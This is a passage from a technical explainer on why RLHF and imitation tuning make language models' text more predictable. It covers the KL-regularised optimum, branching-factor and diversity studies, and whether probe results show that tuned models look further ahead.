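The ratio can rise either because a model gets worse at predicting human text or because its own sentences become less surprising to it. Sui also reports surprisal on the models' own sentences, and multiplying that by the ratio gives an estimate of surprisal on human text. For Gemma-3-4B on stories from *The New Yorker*, the ratio rose from 2.21 to 3.92 while surprisal on the model's own text fell from 1.14 to 0.76. The implied surprisal on human text rose from about 2.5 to 3.0, which corresponds to perplexity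 rising from roughly 12 to 20.

The same calculation on these stories gives an increase for nine of the 11 pairs and almost no change for OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Llama-3.1-8B is among the nine, with a rise from about 2.4 to 2.6, even though its ratio stayed flat. The estimates are rough because a product of medians isn't the median of the products, and because Sui could get exact probabilities only for each model's 20 most likely tokens and had to approximate the rest. Still, the estimates suggest that most newer tuned models remain worse than their base models at predicting human-written text.

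This loss seems to depend on model size. In the OLMo 2 family, tuning increased Sui's surprisal ratio by 38% at 7B but by 8% at 32B, and it had a smaller effect on the larger models in the OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families. Li and colleagues ran their probes only on a 7B model, so a larger pair of base and RLHF models might show a smaller difference.

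## Why does RLHF make a model's own text more predictable?

RLHF makes a model's text more predictable partly because of its training objective. Even a run that maximised this objective perfectly would often put most of the probability on fewer answers than before.

### What the best solution looks like

Averaged over the answers a model writes, the penalty in that objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training, π, and the imitation-trained model it starts from, π₀. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, RLHF maximises

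J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both sums run over every possible answer y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J. The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

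J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J.

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In an invented example, a prompt has four possible continuations and β is 0.5.

| Continuation | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Probability at the optimum |
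|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. In bits it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 2 for four equally likely continuations. Here it falls from 1.85 to 0.88 bits. A and D have the same reward, so A remains four times as likely as D.

The penalty keeps the model from always writing C. At the optimum, J is 1.31, compared with 1.20 for a model that always writes C and 0.70 for the starting model. A smaller β weakens the penalty, and at β = 0.25 the probability of C rises to 97%. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best model would write only the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward matched human preferences exactly.

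Reweighting doesn't always lower entropy. If every answer has the same reward, the probabilities don't change. If the reward is higher for rare answers, entropy can rise. Suppose one answer has probability 0.9 and reward 0, while another has probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. Entropy falls when the reward is higher for answers that were already likely, or when it is so much higher for a small group of answers that the rest become very unlikely.

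An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any reward-based factor is still zero. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear during training, so its reward can't influence the weights. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimal model, and presents this as protection against collapse. The protection is weak, because continuation D meets this condition with a probability below 1%.

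The formula applies to whole answers, but a model chooses one token at a time. Suppose A and B begin with "The", while C and D begin with "In". The probability that the first word is "In" rises from 0.30 to 0.81, even though the reward was for the whole of C. A model that matched the optimum would favour "In" because of what tends to follow it. A general preference for "In" would have the same effect, so the model wouldn't need to represent any particular ending when choosing the first word.

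Lower entropy at each step also limits the uncertainty about later tokens. The entropy of a stretch of text is the sum of the average entropies at its steps, and the uncertainty about its last token can't exceed that sum. If each step has 0.3 bits of entropy on average, a reader who knows the text so far has at most 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the token at n = 2.

### How concentrated is a tuned model's text?

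Li and colleagues measured the concentration in Llama 2 models. They had base and RLHF models continue passages from 11 datasets, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and recorded the next-token probabilities on both the generated and original text.

On its own text, the RLHF model gave its most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base model's average was well below 0.7 on both kinds of text. This difference compounds over several tokens. If three consecutive tokens each had a probability of 0.9, their joint probability would be 0.73, compared with 0.34 if each had a probability of 0.7.

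Li and colleagues also counted how many tokens in the vocabulary had a probability above 10⁻⁸. At both 7B and 70B, the RLHF model had fewer such tokens than the base model when each was run on its own text. On the original text, the RLHF model had slightly more. The RLHF model was therefore most confident on the kind of text it writes, which is also what the reward stage trains it on, so RLHF hadn't simply raised its confidence on all text.

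The RLHF models also had lower perplexity on their own text than the base models had on theirs. Restricting a base model to more likely tokens during sampling would make it look more confident, so Li and colleagues generated text from the 70B base model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The base model was still less confident on this text than the 70B RLHF model was on text sampled with p = 0.9.

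Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extended such measurements to Llama 3 and summarised them as a branching factor,

B = exp( H(y₁, …, y_N) / N ),

where H is the entropy of an answer with N tokens, measured with natural logarithms. A model that chose evenly between four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. The researchers drew 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and p = 0.9, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to story writing. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower for tuned models than for their base models. At the start of an answer the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

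The branching factor usually fell as an answer grew longer, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues tested the cause by replacing the beginning of an answer with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from the model conditioning on its own output, while tuning sets the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. Probing tends to be easier at later positions, so a probe comparison should use the same positions in both models' answers.

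The size of the gap in predictability also depends on the sampling rule. Yang and colleagues also sampled answers to science and maths exam questions at temperature 0.6, where the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its tuned version. For the 8B version of Llama 3.1, it was 1.35 before tuning and 1.31 after. These gaps of a few hundredths are far smaller than a factor of two to five, though temperature may not fully explain why, since exam questions may leave less room for variation than stories. The sampling rule in Li and colleagues' probe experiment is unknown, so the gap there could have been large or small.

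### Which stage of training is responsible?

Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 were both trained first by imitation and then on preferences, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage made their text more predictable. The formula for π* describes only the preference stage, and imitation may already have removed much of the entropy before then.

Training a model to imitate sample answers can make its text less varied even without any reward, because the model learns to reproduce whatever uniformity those answers have. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this drop in variety on its own and reports that a different loss function, which treats rare examples more evenly, preserves more variety.

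An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), isolated the reward stage. The researchers trained a 7B LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with PPO, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The PPO model's summaries were much less varied than the imitation-trained model's, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as measured by sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference on any measure, which the researchers attribute to metrics designed for shorter outputs. The summary results show that PPO can reduce variety further after imitation, but the comparison didn't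 include the base model, so we can't tell how much variety imitation had already removed.

Yang and colleagues used one story-writing task to measure the branching factor at every training stage of models whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. In a pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, imitation lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training with either DPO or PPO lowered it to 2.17. Imitation accounted for about nine-tenths of the total drop.

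This share varies between the OLMo 2 models. In the 7B model, imitation lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%, but in the 13B model, imitation lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

Iterative DPO repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest answers. In the RLHFlow pipeline, it preserved some of the variety that ordinary DPO removed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the latest answers expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of preferences leaves out. But PPO also trains on the model's latest answers, and it narrowed the text as much as ordinary DPO did, so using the latest answers can't alone explain why iterative DPO preserved more variety.

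In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether the training data matter as much as the method. They followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. Think is trained to imitate long reasoning traces from two other models. Instruct starts from the imitation-trained Think model and is trained to imitate answers from a broader mix of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skips imitation and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

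| Version | Change with imitation | Change with DPO | Change with reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Instruct's 38-point loss is measured from the base model, although its imitation stage started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity. Training on Instruct's broader data restored some of that diversity, which suggests that the variety of the sample answers matters more than imitation itself.

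We can't tell from Karouzos and colleagues' results what RLHF does, because the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used mainly checkable rewards. With these, a program checks, for example, whether a maths answer is correct, and no reward model scores human preferences. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Fully maximising such a reward could in theory leave the model giving only a few answers, but RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity on average, possibly because training stopped far short of that point.

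The average also hides large losses on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct method. Some of the loss in post-training comes from eliminating mistakes, which vary more than correct answers do. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a Python programming test and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

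Variety in meaning differs from uncertainty about the next token. Think's stories were more alike in content than the base model's but more varied in wording. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that imitation and reward training affect token-level variety and variety between answers differently. A probe for later tokens depends on wording, so the branching factor is the more relevant measure here.

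*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measured token entropy while varying how long a model trained by imitation before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Entropy was 0.227 nats after one pass through the sample answers and 0.120 after 5.8 passes. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, draws several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. By the paper's "worst token" measure, the briefly trained Qwen model had 4.3 times the entropy of the heavily trained one at step 10, and 12.3 times by step 400.

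The paper describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a low-entropy model writes nearly identical answers in each group of eight, leaving few differences in reward to learn from. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy. The share of the narrowing caused by reinforcement learning therefore depends on the starting model and the training data.

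### Does RLHF only filter what the base model could already write?

The formula for π* can also be read as Bayesian inference. The model's starting distribution is the prior, and the reward is evidence about which answers are acceptable. The optimum is then the posterior, which is the starting distribution conditioned on acceptability. Korbak and colleagues argue that this describes RLHF better than the usual picture of an agent seeking reward.

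The simplest case is a rule that a chatbot must never swear. Conditioning sets the probability of every answer that contains a swear word to zero and scales up the others in proportion. If B and D in the earlier example contained swear words, A would rise from 0.4 to 0.67 and C from 0.2 to 0.33.

A graded reward works like a filter that sometimes rejects acceptable answers. Suppose we draw one of the same four continuations from the starting model and keep it with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where r is its original reward and 2 is the highest reward. We keep C every time, B about 14% of the time, and A and D about 2% of the time. We keep around a quarter of all draws, and 80% of those are C, as in the table. On this view, a tuned model behaves as though someone had filtered the starting model's answers, but it doesn't have to generate and discard the rejected ones.

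In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a base model as a predictor of what text the world would contain. A prompt conditions the prediction on some text having appeared, and they suggest that fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, can also condition it. They are unsure whether this is the best description of RLHF models.

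An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the conditioning view. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of an answer, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor then fell. The base model could evidently continue predictably after a few words in the style of a tuned model. The experiment favours this result to some extent, because the tuned model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain.

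Lake, Choi and Durrett reached a related conclusion in 2024. According to Li and colleagues' summary, RLHF appears to narrow the model's outputs to a subset of the base model's distribution, and prompting the base model can only partly reproduce this effect. The cross-model probe result is consistent with this, since the base model's states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's states predicted the base model's text.

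The other evidence comes from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the base Olmo 3 model gave the right answer on 56% of single attempts and Olmo 3 Think on 93%. But when Karouzos and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem, every model they tested solved 94–97% of the problems. Post-training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally, as a filter would. These were school maths problems, however, and harder tasks could give a different result.

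Some findings don't fit the idealised filter. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty (a larger β) made the summaries for each post less varied, although it should bring the optimum closer to the starting model and so restore the variety that RLHF removed. Their trained models were probably some way from the optimum. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning also often settles on a few of several equally rewarded outputs. The idealised filter would preserve their relative probabilities, as it did for A and D.

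*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such departures. A network may be unable to represent π* exactly, so training has to settle on another model that the network can represent. In an invented example, one model writes valid answers 90% of the time and has a divergence of 1 from the starting model. Another repeats a few safe answers, is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. With a reward of 1 for a valid answer and a penalty of β times the divergence, the first scores 0.90 − β and the second 0.99 − 5β. The repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.0225, even though a perfect filter would keep every valid answer the starting model could write. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, so it doesn't establish how often real training runs collapse for this reason.

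The filter describes reward training better than it describes imitation. The Think model learned from traces that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written, which could include text that its own base model would almost never produce. The formula for π* has no term for answers that come from outside the model. In most of the pipelines that Yang et al. and Karouzos et al. examined, imitation also caused the largest drop in variety. The filter explains why reward training can make text more predictable, but much of the difference between a base model and a chat model may come from the sample answers that developers chose for imitation.

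## Do RLHF models look further ahead, or is their text just easier to predict?

Li and colleagues found higher probe accuracy for the RLHF model than for the base model. They acknowledge that the RLHF model's more predictable text could explain the difference, but its states could also reveal more about later words. Supporting the second explanation would require showing that the RLHF model's states reveal more than the base model's about words that are equally hard for both models to guess.

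### How much could confidence alone explain?

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues grouped their test positions by GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction. The accuracy of their learned prompt at n = 1 rose steeply with that confidence.

| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy at n = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The same trend appeared at n = 2 and n = 3. All these results came from one set of weights, so training can't explain the differences between rows.

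In an invented example, a base model's text has 55% of its positions in the lowest band, 20% in the next, 10% in the third and 15% in the highest. With the accuracies above, the overall score is about 48%. A tuned model's text has 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of its positions in the same bands, so its overall score is 70%. The tuned model scores 22 points higher even though accuracy within each band is the same for both models. A shift of this kind is realistic, given how much more confident Li and colleagues' RLHF model was on its own text.

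The size of the gap in this example means little, because a linear probe on Llama 2 wouldn't match the learned prompt's accuracy in each band. GPT-J's states may also contain more information about later words at positions where the model is confident, so grouping by confidence can't separate the two explanations. The example still shows that a large gap could appear without any change in how well a probe predicts later words from the states.

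### Why can higher accuracy mean less information?

Mutual information measures how much a hidden state reduces uncertainty about a later token:

I = H(token) − H(token given state).

The first term is the token's entropy without knowledge of the state, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose the word at the position of interest is always one of four, and the probe's errors fall evenly on the three wrong words.

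| | Four equally likely words | One word at 90%, the others sharing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always guessing the commonest word | 25% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 60% | 92% |
| Entropy before reading the state | 2.00 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Entropy after reading the state | 1.60 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information from the state | 0.40 bits | 0.10 bits |

The probe with 92% accuracy gets a quarter as much information from the hidden state as the probe with 60% accuracy, because guessing without the hidden state would already be right 90% of the time on the first probe's task.

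Comparing raw bits across different texts is also misleading, because it tends to favour the model with varied text, whereas accuracy tends to favour the model with predictable text. The predictable text had only 0.63 bits of uncertainty to remove, while the varied text had 2.00, of which the probe removed 0.40. As a share of the available uncertainty, the probes removed 16% for the predictable text and 20% for the varied text, a much smaller difference than in raw bits.

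Another limitation of mutual information is that its maximum is the same for any two models reading the same text. A network computes its hidden states from the text it has read, so no state can have more mutual information with a later token than that text has. The models can still differ in how easily a simple probe extracts the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with encryption in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can't use that information.

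*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) deals with this by limiting the methods allowed for making the prediction. Let V be the set of allowed probes, for example all linear ones, and let R be a hidden state. The uncertainty about a token Y that remains after the best allowed probe has read R is

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y),

where f[R](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the actual token. The usable information is then

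I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

H_V(Y) is the loss of the best guess that ignores the state, which for a linear probe is the unigram baseline. If the loss on some text is 9 bits per token for that baseline and 6 for the probe, the state supplies 3 usable bits per token. With no limit on the probes, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information.

In terms of usable information, a model looks further ahead if a linear probe can extract more about later tokens from its hidden states. RLHF could cause this by rearranging what the network computes, even if the text contains no more information about those tokens. But a low value of usable information may reflect the choice of probes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* gave two-layer networks the states from every layer and position so far, on text from a synthetic grammar with 32 tokens. Even these probes gave no stable signal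 about long-range structure, whereas mutual information between compressed states did.

### Comparing states on the same text

The surest way to remove the effect of the text is to have both models read the same passages and to probe both sets of states for the same later tokens. A full comparison has four accuracies. Suppose they came out like this:

| Hidden states from | Accuracy on base text | Accuracy on RLHF text |
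|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 50% |
| RLHF model | 30% | 50% |

In the own-text test, the RLHF model scores 50% and the base model 30%. In the cross-model test, the base model's states score 50% on RLHF text, and the RLHF model's states score 30% on base text. These scores reproduce both of Li and colleagues' findings, even though the two models' states are equally informative. Their comparisons run along the diagonals of this table, so the states and the text change together. Only a comparison within a column isolates the effect of the states, because the text stays the same.

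The two published findings do establish something when taken together. Write a(B, R) for the accuracy of a probe on the base model's states predicting RLHF text, and likewise for the other combinations. The own-text gap O and the cross-model gap C are

O = a(R, R) − a(B, B),

C = a(B, R) − a(R, B).

Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

O + C = [ a(B, R) − a(B, B) ] + [ a(R, R) − a(R, B) ].

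Each bracket compares RLHF text with base text while keeping the states fixed. Li and colleagues found that O and C are both positive, so the sum is positive, and RLHF text must be easier to predict on average over the two models' states. Subtracting them gives

O − C = [ a(R, R) − a(B, R) ] + [ a(R, B) − a(B, B) ],

where each bracket compares RLHF states with base states on fixed text. This difference can be positive, negative or zero. If the own-text gap is larger than the cross-model gap, the RLHF model's states are more informative on average, and if it is smaller, the base model's are. The published directions of the two gaps leave the sign of O − C open.

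The invented accuracies below all reproduce both published findings.

| Case | Base states, base text | RLHF states, base text | Base states, RLHF text | RLHF states, RLHF text | O − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States equally informative | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| RLHF states better on both texts | 30% | 35% | 45% | 60% | +20 |
| Base states better on both texts | 35% | 25% | 55% | 45% | −20 |
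| Each model's states better on its own text | 35% | 25% | 45% | 55% | 0 |

The last case shows that an average of zero can hide real differences, so a study should report all four accuracies. RLHF models predict existing documents less well than base models do, which suggests that their hidden states would also be worse at predicting later words in base text, as in the last two cases. No published result shows which model's states better predict later words in RLHF text, and the claim that RLHF models look further ahead depends on that comparison.

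This analysis assumes that both models read the text whose later tokens the probe predicts, but Li and colleagues don't confirm this. If the models didn't both read that text, we couldn't attribute differences within a column to their hidden states alone.

### Do RLHF states hold a subset of the base model's information?

Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF states hold a subset of the base model's information, but they base this on C, which is also positive when the states don't differ at all. Their claim can be tested within each column, because if it is true, base states should do at least as well as RLHF states on either text. If RLHF states did better on RLHF text, the claim would be false for the information that a linear probe can use.

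Even if base states did better on both texts, the RLHF states might still contain information that the base states lack. Suppose a probe on the base states is right at 50% of positions and a probe on the RLHF states is right at 40%. If the base probe is also right at all the positions in that 40%, the RLHF states may add nothing. If the base probe is wrong at a quarter of them, an ideal combination of the two probes could be right at 60% of positions, and each model's states would contain some information missing from the other's.

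Conditional probing can test this directly. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline representation joined to the representation of interest, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, so that both probes have the same size. The difference in their performance estimates what the representation adds:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

The paper's case study used ELMo. Subtracting the score of the context-free word vectors left 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. When the probes also received those word vectors, the values were 0.22 and 0.20. Part of the second layer's apparent loss was therefore information already available from the word itself.

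For the subset claim, B would be the base model's state, R the RLHF model's state at the same position of the same text, and Y a later token. If the claim is true, R should add almost nothing to B in predicting Y, while B should add a clearly positive amount to R, since the RLHF states would lack some of what the base states contain. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the same conditional quantity for comparing representations. A small positive value would need careful interpretation, because two separately trained networks may make different random errors, and joining their states can average some of these out.

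### Does matching diversity remove the problem?

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that low diversity doesn't fully explain why RLHF models are so confident on their own text. To match diversity, they varied the nucleus threshold and measured the share of distinct word sequences in the models' answers.

| Llama 2 7B model | Threshold p | Distinct single tokens | Distinct two-token sequences | Distinct four-token sequences |
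|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 9.34% | 42.26% | 82.79% |
| Base | 0.7 | 4.15% | 17.29% | 39.79% |
| RLHF | 0.9 | 4.03% | 17.29% | 45.14% |

Lowering the base model's threshold to 0.7 makes its text about as varied as the RLHF model's at 0.9, and slightly less varied in longer sequences. The 70B models roughly match at the same two settings. Li and colleagues' evidence on confidence comes from the 70B pair, where the base model was less confident than the RLHF model even when decoded greedily.

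The control therefore covers next-token confidence in the 70B model, but not the probes, which read a 7B model's hidden states and predicted tokens further ahead. Greater confidence at equal diversity also wouldn't be evidence for richer hidden states over easier text, because an RLHF model that is surer of each word is also less uncertain about its later words.

A model's confidence can also be a poor measure of how predictable its sampled text is. Suppose a base model gives its top two choices probabilities of 0.65 and 0.10. With p = 0.7, nucleus sampling keeps only those two and rescales them to about 0.87 and 0.13. The model's confidence is 0.65, but its top choice appears about 87% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the top choice, so the text so far determines every later token, however unsure the model is. A base model could therefore be less confident than an RLHF model and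 still write text that is just as easy to predict.

Repeating the probe experiment with the 7B models at these two thresholds would be a better test. If the own-text gap disappeared, the difference in sampled variety probably caused the original gap. If it remained, the texts could still differ in ways that counts of distinct sequences don't capture. Those counts measure repetition across a collection of answers, but a probe's accuracy depends on how uncertain each later token is given the text before it.

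### Could predictability itself be a sign of looking ahead?

Li and colleagues argue that an agent producing a long, coherent answer must make its future actions largely predictable to itself. On this view, predictable text is partly the result of looking ahead. If an RLHF model chose the end of a sentence early, the sentence would become more predictable, and a control that compared only equally predictable text would remove some of the effect that researchers want to detect.

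A model can write predictable text without representing the ending in an early hidden state. The text may follow a simple pattern, or reward training may have raised the probability of a stock phrase one word at a time. Probes on matched text can show whether an RLHF model's hidden states reveal more about later words than the base model's do. To find out whether a representation of the ending produces the predictable text, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the output changes.

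### Setting a floor and a ceiling

Own-text tests are still useful, because a model may look ahead only when it writes in its own style. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to compare probe scores across data that differ in predictability. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs can already achieve, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from everything the model received. The normalised score is

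U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model had to infer how much their true effects differed. Garg used a probe to predict the studies' total precision from the model's hidden states, and compared this with the best prediction from the reported sampling variances alone.

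| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell too, and the probe recovered a similar share of what was available. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the representation became worse. RLHF could have the opposite effect, raising raw accuracy by making the text easier to predict while the share recovered stays the same.

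Subtracting a baseline isn't enough to avoid this. Garg also used linear probes to measure how much the hidden states added to a probe that already had the simple inputs, as conditional probing does. The gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the shifted data, but its share of the available range stayed at 0.95.

For later tokens, the floor could come from a bigram or unigram model fitted separately to each model's text. To estimate the ceiling, a researcher could sample many continuations from the same position, using the model that wrote the text. If "York" appears at n = 1 in 70 of 100 continuations and no other token is as common, no probe can be right much more than 70% of the time at such positions. Both the floor and the ceiling should be higher for RLHF text. On very predictable text they may be nearly equal, so small errors in either estimate would change U considerably.

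For a simpler comparison, researchers could take the same continuations, match positions from the two texts by how uncertain the later token is, and compare the probes within each group. The matched positions may be unrepresentative, because very uncertain positions are common in base text but unusual in RLHF text. This method complements a test of both models on the same text but can't replace it.

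Garg also computed floors from the input text alone for four well-known probing studies of language models, on topics such as geography and truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. None of the four studies compared a base model with its RLHF version on how well their hidden states predict later tokens.

### What happens to probes when developers tune a model?

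Several studies have probed base and tuned models on the same text, but for properties other than later tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. A tuned lens applies a learned linear map and a constant shift to a middle layer's state, then uses the model's decoder to turn the result into a next-token prediction. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and used both on Vicuna's states.

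On conversations from the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, the two lenses showed no significant difference. On RedPajama, a collection resembling LLaMA's training text, the divergence from Vicuna's final prediction was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with the transferred lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses. The largest gap is bigger than it looks, though, because an English token often covers about four bytes, so 0.3 bits per byte would exceed one bit per token. The lens also predicts only the next token (n = 0).

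A probe transferred from one model to another tests whether information is still in the same place, whereas a newly trained probe tests only whether the information is present. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used both kinds to detect harmful requests. The study trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and one fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. All models in a family received identical prompts.

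The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the transferred probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Llama-3.1-8B is the most relevant of the four because its instruction-tuned version went through RLHF.

| States | Probe | AUC |
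|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Trained on the base model | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Trained on the base model | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Trained on the Instruct model | 0.948 |

New probes scored higher on all eight successors than on their base models, so post-training apparently made harmfulness slightly easier to read from the hidden states. The prompts are the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. The increases ranged from 0.003 to 0.052, and the probes had only 450 prompts for training and testing, so the smaller increases may be noise. Developers train chat models to treat harmful requests differently, so a gain on harmfulness needn't mean that the states reveal more about later words.

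In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning alone. Their states hardly differed from the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. If RLHF's reward stage also changes states this little, most of the difference between a base model and a chat model would come from imitation. But reward training that follows imitation may have a different effect, and the measurement averaged only the last eight tokens of each prompt.

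Post-training can lower a probe's accuracy as well as raise it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested probes for whether statements are true, using Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its instruction-tuned version. When each probe was tested on its own model's states, accuracy on statements about cities rose from 93.78% for the base model to 95.90% for the tuned model, but accuracy on statements about inventors fell from 91.08% to 87.93%. On translations from Spanish, the base model's probe scored 88.83% on the tuned model's states, almost five points higher than the tuned model's own probe. Training two probes separately can therefore create differences of several points that have little to do with what the states contain.

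Other results suggest that post-training changes how a network turns its states into output more than it changes the states. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tests how well one can predict whether an answer will be correct in base and instruction-tuned models of four sizes. Probes on the last layer's state before the answer had an average AUC 0.08 higher for the tuned models. When the researchers instead used the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, the gap was 0.29. The paper concludes that instruction tuning partly changes the information in the states but substantially changes how they are mapped to output.

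This comparison only partly solves the problem of different targets. Both models receive the same questions, but each probe predicts whether its own model will answer correctly, and the two models get different questions right. The output measure is also closely tied to the result it predicts, because a model that picks its most probable option is correct whenever the correct option has the highest probability.

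*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) avoids both difficulties by testing six base models and their post-trained versions on facts about a given text, such as whether a person or an AI wrote it. Probes of every model's hidden states distinguished human from AI text well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average post-training made those answers less sensitive to the difference. Probes of every model were also nearly perfect at detecting whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered that question poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

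Laubrock then copied hidden states between versions of the same model to find which positions carried the change. From the middle layers onwards, the change in answers to the authorship question transferred when the copied states came from positions after the text, but not when they came from the text itself. This held in both models for which the study had checkpoints from each training stage. If look-ahead follows the same pattern, probes on ordinary documents could find little difference between a base model and its RLHF version even if their states differed where an answer begins.

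## Do passages that recur across answers show a plan?

Besides probing hidden states, Li and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the text itself. They collected many answers to the same prompt and found that the same passages kept appearing in the RLHF model's answers, word for word and in the same order. They call these passages anchor spans and suggest that the spans work like an outline.

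### Finding the recurring passages

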